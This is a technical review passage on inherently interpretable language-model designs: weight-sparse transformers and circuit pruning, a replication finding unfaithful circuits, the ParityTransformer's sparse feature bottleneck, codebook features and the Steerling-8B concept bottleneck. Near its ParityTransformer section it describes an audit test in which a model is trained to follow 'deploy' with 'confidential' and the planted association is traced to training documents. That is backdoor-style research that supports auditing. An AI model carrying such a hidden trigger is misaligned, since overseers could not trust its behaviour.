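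The model starts dense. Over the first half of training, the share of nonzero weights falls steadily to a target, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also applied a milder limit to the activations, keeping the largest quarter and setting the others to zero.

If only 1 in 100 weights is nonzero, a neuron that could have read all 2,048 channels reads about 20. This makes superposition hard to use, because reading a feature spread over hundreds of channels takes hundreds of connections, and few neurons have that many.

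One part of the model stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any other. Because of this table, the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs, and people can read the table directly.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one task, it chooses whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable, based on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

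For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest set of the model's nodes and edges that can still do the task. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Every node gets a switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text, so it no longer carries any information about the current input. The algorithm then adjusts all the switches together to minimise

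$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes still on and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs. Gao and colleagues ran this 256 times for each model and task, with different settings. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right answer. As a check, they also switched off only the circuit and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the task collapsed.

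### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The token embeddings write the opening quote into the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read it. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
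3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look and the second neuron's signal as the thing to copy. The last token therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
4. A positive copied value makes the closing double quote more likely, and a negative one the single quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have traced the circuit without starting from the task.

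They also checked part of the explanation on ordinary training text. The circuit treats the last token's query, the signal used to find matching tokens, as a constant, which is a close but not exact simplification. Holding the query constant everywhere raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147.

### Counting brackets, and an attack on the count

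A second task is to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The model tracks nesting depth crudely. A channel in layer 2 detects open brackets, and an attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far. A second head, in layer 4, makes two closing brackets more likely when the average exceeds a threshold. In simplified form, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

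An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. With $k$ open brackets among $n$ tokens, the signal is proportional to $k/n$. At 20 tokens, this ratio is 0.10 for a nested list with two open brackets and 0.05 for a flat list with one. If the nested list grows to 100 tokens with no more open brackets, its ratio falls to 0.02, below that of the short flat list.

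Gao and colleagues used this to predict two mistakes. Stray open brackets in a comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should make it use only one. Both predictions were right, and the second held for the full, unpruned model. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake on long lists. They may count in the same way, but small models can do badly on long inputs for other reasons.

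To simplify the diagram, the team merged parts that seemed redundant and left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections between them. They think it would be hard to find this circuit without knowing the task. They could explain only roughly how the model does a third task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string. Each of the three tasks took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked them because their circuits looked simple.

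### Circuit size and capability

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Equal loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

To see how interpretability trades off against capability, Gao and colleagues plotted loss against average circuit size for models of many widths and sparsities. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. Doubling the width in this way gives the model more possible connections to choose from and halves the number of nonzero weights per neuron.

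So far this works only for small models. Gao and colleagues write that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable "remains a challenge", and the 2026 conference version repeats the statement. Even GPT-2 small, from 2019, has more nonzero parameters than that.

Nor can a developer simply train for longer to win back capability. More training text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

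Circuit size is also only a rough measure of how easy a circuit is to understand. A circuit with few nodes can still be hard to explain if the nodes carry information in how strongly they are active. Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Wider models tolerated this better. So did models with more nonzero weights, but their circuits are larger, so they are more readable by one measure and less readable by the other. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

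### Why the zeros don't save compute

Running a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 on a graphics processor still takes substantial compute because of where the zeros are, even though multiplying by zero takes no work in theory.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its tensor cores, which are units built for matrix multiplication, and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Tensor cores are fast because they work on solid blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered, a block of that size contains about 33 of them among its 32,768 entries. Almost no block is all zeros, so the processor can't skip blocks and has to move and multiply every entry.

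Gao and colleagues considered several ways around this:

- **Slower cores.** The processor's general-purpose cores can skip individual zeros, but they have about a sixteenth of the throughput. The team found them faster only when less than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero.
- **Regular zeros.** Tensor cores have a special mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four. It can at most double the speed, and in practice it gained less.
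- **New chips.** A chip for scattered weights would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit. The wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic, so Gao and colleagues conclude that these models can never match dense ones in efficiency.

Another problem is that the compute and memory needed for training depend on the total number of weights, which is 1,000 times the number of nonzero weights when only 1 in 1,000 is nonzero. To decide which weights should become nonzero again, the algorithm needs an update for every weight, and computing those updates means multiplying two dense matrices. AdamW also stores two running averages for each weight, and the models got worse when the team discarded most of these averages.

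Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times more compute for both training and inference. Part of this comes from immature methods. Many neurons end up dead, and the team chose code that was easy to change over code that was fast. They suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. But they fitted no scaling law, so the range describes small models and might be quite different for large ones. Making the activations sparse instead of the weights takes much less compute, and Mack and colleagues did this with the ParityTransformer.

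### Uses that don't require a frontier model

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. Leo Gao, who led the project, calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but says the team accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

Gao and colleagues say in their announcement that they mainly hope to train one fully interpretable model of moderate capability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. If small and large transformers share the same kinds of circuit, researchers would then know what to look for in a frontier model.

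Even a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would be expensive to train at the current penalty. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A sparse equivalent would need $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$, about as much as a frontier training run. Better data and training methods would reduce the compute needed, since a dense model can now match GPT-3 with far less, but a lab would still spend a great deal on a model it couldn't sell.

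A second idea is to train a sparse model as a translation of an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues connect the two models with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion and requires a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone.

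The team tried this on a four-layer dense model. One channel in its sparse partner recorded whether a string opened with a single or double quote. When the team changed the channel's value from double to single and passed the change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, as if the line had started with `while`.

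These edits show that a sparse model can help locate information in a dense one. It is harder to establish whether the two models compute in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that the same tokens tend to be hard to predict for both, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. But *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made GPT-2's attention sparse after training and found that the sparse and dense circuits overlapped by only about 40 to 50 percent. Unlike bridges, that method didn't try to preserve the original circuits, so the overlap might be higher for bridged models.

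Bridging a whole frontier model would also take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse partner only on text about one important topic, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would leave most of the frontier model unexplained, but it could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests addressing the inefficiency with more efficient training methods or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach without training a separate sparse model. It approximates each weight matrix $W$ of a dense model by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from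 a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model had 26.8 million nonzero weights and reached a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens. They also used the OpenAI method to train a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, which reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

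The comparison doesn't count the text that GPT-2 originally trained on, but a lab with a finished dense model has already done that training. A bigger limitation is that people would be studying an approximation of the dense model. Without fine-tuning, the approximation errors added up over the layers and the loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

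### Whether the circuits are faithful

Pruning finds a small set of nodes that can do a task, but the full model may not use those nodes to do it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication published in February 2026, suggests that it often doesn't. Drori trained two-layer sparse models with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights on simple children's stories. The dense model used for comparison had 1.4 million.

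The original result mostly held up. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, which was to tell questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and by less. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether they matched the models they came from, and found four problems:

- **Nonsense tasks.** Drori asked for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. No model would have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 percent accurate. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10.
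- **Missing attention.** In one full model, an attention head looked back at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and still got the right answer.
- **Changed meanings.** One node responded to female names in the pruned circuit and to male names in the full model.
- **Wrong rules.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned only on sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 attempts, 77 produced an accurate circuit, and many of those used the wrong rule. They failed when both names had the same gender, where the full model was right 81 percent of the time.

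The final normalisation layer may be part of the explanation, because its rescaling can amplify weak signals, as in the SoLU models. A few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can have a large effect once pruning has removed the others. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They followed the right rule more often in one model but less often in another, so the rescaling can't be the whole problem.

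In an important departure from OpenAI's method, Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because that gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post reports that averages generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments.

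Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a formal reply, but they had already conceded part of the criticism in their paper. They wrote that the circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a strict test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs. Early on, they found this test much harder to pass than one that freezes nodes at their average values. They defended using averages by arguing that pushing a model into an unnatural state should hurt its performance far more often than help it.

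That defence would hold for a random set of nodes, but pruning searches a huge number of sets for one that scores well, so it can find the rare cases where the unnatural state helps. The nonsense task is an example, though it used zeros instead of averages. Another comment under Drori's post proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch back on. Bushnaq and colleagues built a similar test into their decomposition of an ordinary model's weights.

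Yan and colleagues add some independent evidence from a sparse model they trained from scratch. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit did almost no harm or even helped, so the model can't have depended on it. However, they left out the limit on activations and chose nodes by estimated importance, a method that Gao and colleagues had found to work much worse than learned switches.

The dispute casts more doubt on OpenAI's 16-fold reduction in circuit size than on its bracket circuit. The bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model on new kinds of input, which an unfaithful circuit would be unlikely to do. The size reduction is an average over circuits produced by the pruning algorithm, and the team examined only three by hand. Drori says the findings are evidence against the pruning method but provide little evidence about sparse training itself, and suggests measuring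 the reduction again with a more faithful method.

### Explaining single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) avoids pruning. It examines whether people can say when a single weight matters, over all the text a model was trained to predict.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". They accepted a rule only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all tokens.

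The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that worked on new text. The last column counts only weights whose rule worked reliably over ten separate samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the figures from the looser test, 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. By the stricter test, the sparse model's share of explainable weights is about six times the dense model's.

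This is good evidence that sparse training makes the weights themselves more readable, and Drori's objection doesn't apply to it because the rest of the model runs normally. It also supports part of the explanation of the string-closing circuit. One weight in that circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. No rule based only on the current token could explain this weight, but a rule that included tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83 out of 1.

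But about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their rules can't express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some of those weights may have a simple explanation that the method misses. They also say that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, but they count the zeros as trivially interpretable. A model with 99 percent zeros would therefore count as 99 percent explained without any analysis of its nonzero weights.

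The rules also specify when a weight matters, but not what it does. In OpenAI's model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. To understand what the model does with those numbers, a researcher would still have to work out how the neuron combines its inputs and which later layers use the result.

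## The ParityTransformer and sparse activations

A model can also be easier to interpret if only a few of its features are active at a time, even if nearly all of its weights are nonzero. Graphics processors handle this much better than scattered zeros in the weights. Mack and colleagues used this approach in the ParityTransformer in July 2026. They estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar capability, compared with 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse transformers. Their design is a version of a 2023 idea that needs less compute.

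### Codebook features

A sparse autoencoder sits outside the model it is used to explain, so the model may not use the features it finds. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) instead inserted lists of vectors, called codebooks, into trained transformers and continued training so that the models could adapt. Each codebook usually held 10,000 vectors, or codes. For every token, the model compares its activations with all the codes, picks the $k$ most similar, and passes on only their sum.

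Each code is either on or off, and a code that is off contributes exactly zero, so features can't stay hidden at low activation as they can in a SoLU model. This severely limits how much information the codes can carry. Choosing 8 codes from 10,000 conveys 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

The clearest test used an artificial language in which a machine moves between 100 states, each written as two digits. Codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues swapped one state's codes for another's, the model predicted the next step as if the machine were in the other state. But this small model could use only one code per codebook, and it made valid moves 64 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the original. A version with 128 active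 codes per codebook made valid moves 96 percent of the time.

The largest language model in the study had 410 million parameters. With eight codes per attention head, its loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.41 to 2.74 nats, slightly worse than that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes, the loss was 2.55 nats. The eight-code version gave good control over topics. When the team replaced all the active codes in the relevant heads with codes for football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5 to 95 percent.

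These figures come from starting with a trained model. Starting with random weights instead cut the share of correctly predicted tokens from 46 to 39 percent. The finished model also generated text 69 percent more slowly than the original, or 51 percent more slowly with a faster search method. Its codebooks needed a lot of memory, holding about 246 million numbers (10,000 codes of 64 numbers for each of 16 heads in 24 layers).

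Larger dictionaries make the memory problem worse. Mack and colleagues put an ordinary sparse dictionary of 32,768 features into every layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which raised the total to 4.5 billion parameters and made training 3.15 times slower per token. With 131,072 features per layer, the model no longer fit in a single processor's memory.

### Directions computed from an index

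The ParityTransformer is a GPT-2-style transformer with a bottleneck before each MLP layer. The bottleneck reads the residual stream, selects a few features, and gives the MLP only their weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of active features, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its direction. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions during training, and the processor has to fetch them from memory. PIRAMID, the research group behind the design, estimates that fetching a number takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as one arithmetic operation on it. The ParityTransformer therefore calculates each direction when needed.

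It can do this because the directions are arbitrary. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will lead to interpretable features if the model can use only a few at once. The rest of the network learns to give those directions meanings, so the designers can choose directions that are easy to compute.

Each direction is computed from the feature's number, written in binary. To get one entry of the vector, the processor counts the ones in a fixed selection of the bits. The entry gets a plus sign if the count is even and a minus sign if it is odd. Whether a count is even or odd is called its parity.

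For a small hypothetical example, take a residual stream of width 6 and 16 features, numbered 0 to 15. Each number has four bits, and each entry of the vector uses its own selection of them:

| Entry | Bits counted | Feature 5 (0101) | Feature 6 (0110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | − | − |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | − | + |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | + | − |
| 4 | 3, 4 | − | − |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | − | − |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4 | + | + |

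Dividing every sign by $\sqrt{6}$ gives vectors of length 1. Features 5 and 6 agree in four entries and disagree in two, so their inner product is $(4-2)/6 = 1/3$. With these selections, every pair of the 16 features has an inner product of either $1/3$ or $-1/3$, so 16 directions fit in six dimensions without any two being close to each other.

Larger widths give much less overlap. The actual selections come from a classical error-correcting code, which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to the team. At a width of 2,048, they guarantee that no two directions have an inner product above about 0.045 in absolute value. The rule for all the directions takes up about 6 kilobytes, while storing 32,768 directions at that width would take 134 megabytes per layer.

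### The top-down search

Computing directions saves memory, but scoring every feature for every token would still take too much arithmetic. The ParityTransformer instead arranges its features in levels, much as an MoE router would if its experts had experts of their own. The small three-level model searches them as follows:

1. The top level has 1,024 features, which are simply the entries of the residual stream. The model reads them and keeps the 16 largest, ignoring signs.
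2. Each of the 16 has 256 children on the second level. The model scores these children, at most 4,096 in all, and keeps 32.
3. Each of the 32 has 256 children on the third level. The model scores at most 8,192 and keeps 64.

The MLP then receives the sum of 112 features. The model has calculated at most 12,288 scores, instead of one for each of its 131,072 features.

The parity rule also reduces the compute needed to score the children. A child's number is its parent's number with certain bits flipped. In the example, flipping the last two bits of feature 5 gives feature 6. This flip always reverses the signs of entries 2 and 3, whatever the parent. The processor can therefore multiply the input by the parent's signs and then apply one fixed matrix that holds the sign changes for all the flips. Every parent on a level uses the same matrix, so they can be scored together in a large matrix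 multiplication, the kind of work graphics processors do best.

The search skips any feature whose parents all scored poorly, even if the feature itself would have matched well. The assignment of parents to features is also random and fixed before training, so the model has to learn concepts that fit it.

In early experiments, up to 90 percent of the features stopped being used. Mack and colleagues solved this by comparing each feature's score with its own running average and spread. Unlike the load-balancing penalty in an MoE, this doesn't push all features to be used equally often, so a feature for a rare concept can stay rare.

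### Calculating the tax

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers of about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They then trained dense models of the same sizes until the losses were within 1 percent. Multiplying the extra tokens by the extra time per token gives the tax:

| ParityTransformer | Tokens | Time per token | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
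| 1.3 billion, two levels | 6.7× | 1.22× | 8.2× |
| 200 million, two levels | 9.4× | 1.47× | 13.8× |
| 200 million, three levels | 9.4× | 2.06× | 19.4× |

The paper gives a range of 8 to 14 for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but the upper end matches the small two-level model, and the larger model's figures give only about 8. A three-level version at 1.3 billion parameters took 1.55 times as long per token as a dense model, so its tax would be about 10 if it needed 6.7 times as many tokens too. PIRAMID also puts the overall tax at about 10 times dense training and attributes most of it to the extra text.

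These results don't establish that the tax shrinks as models grow, because the two dense baselines had different training schedules. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which brings the loss down quickly. The large baseline completed such a schedule in 3 billion tokens. The small one was on a 10-billion-token schedule, and the team stopped it at 2.13 billion, before the learning rate had started to fall. With a shorter schedule run to completion, the small baseline would probably have reached the same loss on less text, so the small model's tax is probably higher than the table shows.

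Another large dense model shows how much the schedule can matter. The team planned to train it on 26 billion tokens but stopped at 6.82 billion, when its loss was close enough to the ParityTransformer's. With this model as the baseline, the token ratio would be 2.9 instead of 6.7. Wen and colleagues warn of the same problem in comparisons of optimizers, whose ranking often changes during a full run.

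The early-stopped baselines give token ratios of 9.4 at the small size and 2.9 at the large one, so the capability penalty may well fall with size, but two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law or show whether the decline would continue.

### Why the ratio may not carry over to larger models

The dense models were trained on very little text. The large one used 2.3 tokens per parameter, while roughly 20 is optimal under the Chinchilla law. At this early stage of training, the loss still falls steeply with more tokens.

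The results therefore show that a ParityTransformer can match a dense model that is very early in its training. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck imposes "no obvious ceiling in capabilities", but a ceiling would be hard to detect this early. By the Chinchilla law, a dense model of the same size trained on all 20 billion tokens would have a loss about 0.36 nats below the ParityTransformer's. The token ratio will stay at 6.7 if the bottleneck only makes each token less useful by a constant factor, but it will grow without limit if the bottleneck also raises the lowest loss the model can reach.

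The 1 percent tolerance has little effect on this small experiment, but it could change an estimate at the frontier by more than a factor of two. The large ParityTransformer's loss was 2.808 and the dense model's was 2.828. The same law implies that the dense model would need about 8 percent more text to close that gap, which would lower the tax from 8.2 to about 7.5. A dense model of any size trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.6 times as much text to lower its loss by 0.02 nats.

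The choice of baseline also favours the ParityTransformer. A 1.3-billion-parameter model is far too large for 3 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law suggests that a dense model with about 270 million parameters, trained on 8.5 billion tokens, could reach the same loss with about 40 percent less compute. Measured against that model, the tax would be close to 14. This estimate is rough because the law was fitted to models trained on different text, and the ParityTransformer might also do better at another size.

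### How its features compare with sparse autoencoders

The design's main advantage is that an MLP can't use anything the bottleneck leaves out, because inactive features are exactly zero. The features are therefore real inputs to the computation.

To test whether this makes them more useful, Mack and colleagues compared the large model with sparse autoencoders trained on the dense baseline. The version of the ParityTransformer they tested had two additional training objectives meant to improve its features. Its loss was 2.842, compared with 2.808 for the version used in the tax calculation, so its tax is slightly higher, at about 8.6.

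One test measured how many features the team had to change to reverse a model's answer. It covered three well-studied circuits:

- **Names.** The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and has to choose Anna.
- **Pronouns.** It chooses "he" or "she" after a stereotyped occupation, as in "The nurse said that".
- **Years.** It completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

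The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks, with the smallest advantage on names, which depends mostly on attention. However, the counting method favoured it, because one edit could replace an active feature with another. The same replacement took two edits in a sparse autoencoder, where each edit changed the value of a single feature.

The choice of layer may also have helped the ParityTransformer. The team edited only the last token. For pronouns and years, they did so at layers 6 and 10 of the ParityTransformer but at layer 1 of the dense model, where less information about the occupation or the first year may have reached that token. The years test also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts. The results favor the ParityTransformer, but they probably exaggerate the difference.

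In a steering test, the team pushed each model towards 100 concepts, such as religion or space, while it continued openings from news stories. A language model rated how strongly the concept came through, from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer's best average was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model. Both scores are low, since very subtle hints of a concept score 0.5. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed fluent under stronger steering. Later bottlenecks may help by discarding parts of the steering change that don't match a strong feature.

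The team also used a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, with two types of autoencoder as comparisons. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, and Matryoshka learns general and specific features together.

| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automated explanation | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

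The ParityTransformer also had almost no feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. *SCALAR* (2025) lists absorption among the faults that create false connections when researchers trace circuits between separately trained autoencoders. A model with less absorption should therefore be easier to trace from layer to layer.

The ParityTransformer's clear weakness is automated explanation, in which a language model uses a description of a feature to predict where it will fire. The lower score means that short descriptions fit the ParityTransformer's features less well. It is little evidence about faithfulness, since autoencoders on untrained models score almost as well as those on trained models. But even a feature that the model uses is of limited help if people can't say what it represents. Karvonen warns in *SAEBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark,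 that better scores on such indirect measures don't reliably lead to better performance in practice.

Mack and colleagues tested whether a ParityTransformer's features could help find the training documents behind an unwanted behaviour. They trained a small ParityTransformer to follow "deploy" with "confidential", then searched 12,900 documents for the 100 that contained this pair. The model's own features were about as useful for the search as those of autoencoders trained on all 12 layers, so an auditor could skip training the autoencoders. However, most of the documents that either method retrieved did not contain the pair.

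### Attention remains unreadable

The bottleneck applies only to the inputs of the MLP layers. Attention still reads the full residual stream, so it can use and copy information that never passes through a named feature. A person could see which features an MLP received without being able to trace how attention brought them there from earlier words.

Mack and colleagues tried putting the bottleneck before attention too. The loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret, so they left it out. Tamkin and colleagues found readable codes in attention, but they constrained each head's output rather than its input. PIRAMID lists attention as an open problem because softmax attention can blend many tokens, especially early in training, even when each token has only a few active features.

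The inside of each MLP is also as dense as before. The bottleneck identifies the inputs, but the weights that combine them are no easier to read than in an ordinary model. The bottleneck's features may not be single concepts either. A feature's positive and negative values usually meant unrelated things, so the researchers had to count each feature as two.

The large model used only 32,768 features, and more might help. PIRAMID cites theoretical work suggesting that a dense MLP can compute with roughly $d^2$ features in superposition, or about 4 million at a width of 2,048. The parity rule can generate that many directions. The group's goal for the second half of 2026 was to make the weights sparser as well, while keeping the total cost below 10 times that of dense training.

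## Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B

The ParityTransformer's features acquire their meanings during training, and people have to interpret them afterwards. With a concept bottleneck, designers choose a list of concepts first, label the training data with them, and train the model to predict the concepts as an intermediate step before its answer. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. A bird classifier might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then predict the species from those estimates alone.

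No list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so Ismail and colleagues later added a second channel for unlabelled concepts. The start-up Guide Labs used that version in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. *Steerling-8B* (2026) presented the model as the first that lets people trace every token it generates to the input, to understandable concepts and to the training data. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs later described how the model works and the trade-offs of its design.

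### How the concepts add up to a score

A standard transformer multiplies the vector $h$ from its last layer by a vector $W_y$ to score how likely each possible token $y$ is. Steerling has a concept module just before this step, which splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. A small network reads $h$ and gives each concept an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The module multiplies each concept's learned direction $K_i$ by its activation and adds up the results. It computes $\hat{u}$ in the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts with directions $U_j$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. The score for token $y$ is then

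$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i^\top W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j^\top W_y) + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one score. Here is a sum with invented numbers for the token "verdict" after "The jury returned its":

| Part | Activation | Effect of its direction on "verdict" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
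| News reporting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Informal tone | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All unlabelled concepts | | | 4.2 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **8.0** |

If someone sets the activation for criminal trials to zero and changes nothing else, the score falls to exactly 5.3.

The three parts always add up to $h$ because the residual is defined as $h$ minus the other two, so the exact sum doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Random directions would also give an exact sum, probably with a larger residual. Deleting the whole module from the finished model would leave its predictions unchanged. The sum is useful only if the concepts account for most of the score and their labels describe them well.

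Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This forces the whole prediction through concepts. The loss rose immediately and never recovered. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the model scored about 31 percent without the residual and 36 percent with it (guessing gives 25). They kept the residual but removed it at random during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

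### Labelling a trillion tokens

To train the labelled concepts, Guide Labs needed labels for its whole training text. It built a pipeline called Atlas:

1. A language model with 24 billion parameters tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million distinct tags.
2. The team grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped the incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates.
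3. A model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to assign the resulting labels and then labelled about 11 billion passages, well over a trillion tokens.

The last step, running a model of that size over 1.24 trillion tokens, takes about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or only 2 percent of the compute used to train Steerling.

Most of the labels are topics, and 38 percent of them fall under science. Only about 80 describe tone, and only 8 concern alignment. The library is therefore much better suited to identifying a text's topic than a model's goals.

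The labels are also noisy. A language model rated how well they fitted new passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present", and the average was 2.94. The same model had written the original tags, although human raters gave slightly higher scores on small samples.

A separate study tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases and rated 17 percent as incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated several possible names without knowing where they came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts. Atlas names its concepts well, but the study didn't involve Steerling, so it can't show that the model uses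 those concepts as people understand them.

### Training on the labels

A label applies to a whole passage, typically about 150 tokens long, and doesn't specify which tokens express the concept. The training objective therefore combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the different tokens $t$:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If a concept has an activation of 0.5 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, the combined value is 0.75. Training pushes this value towards 1 when the passage has the label and towards 0 when it doesn't. Two other objectives train the unlabelled concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave out and penalise overlap between the two groups.

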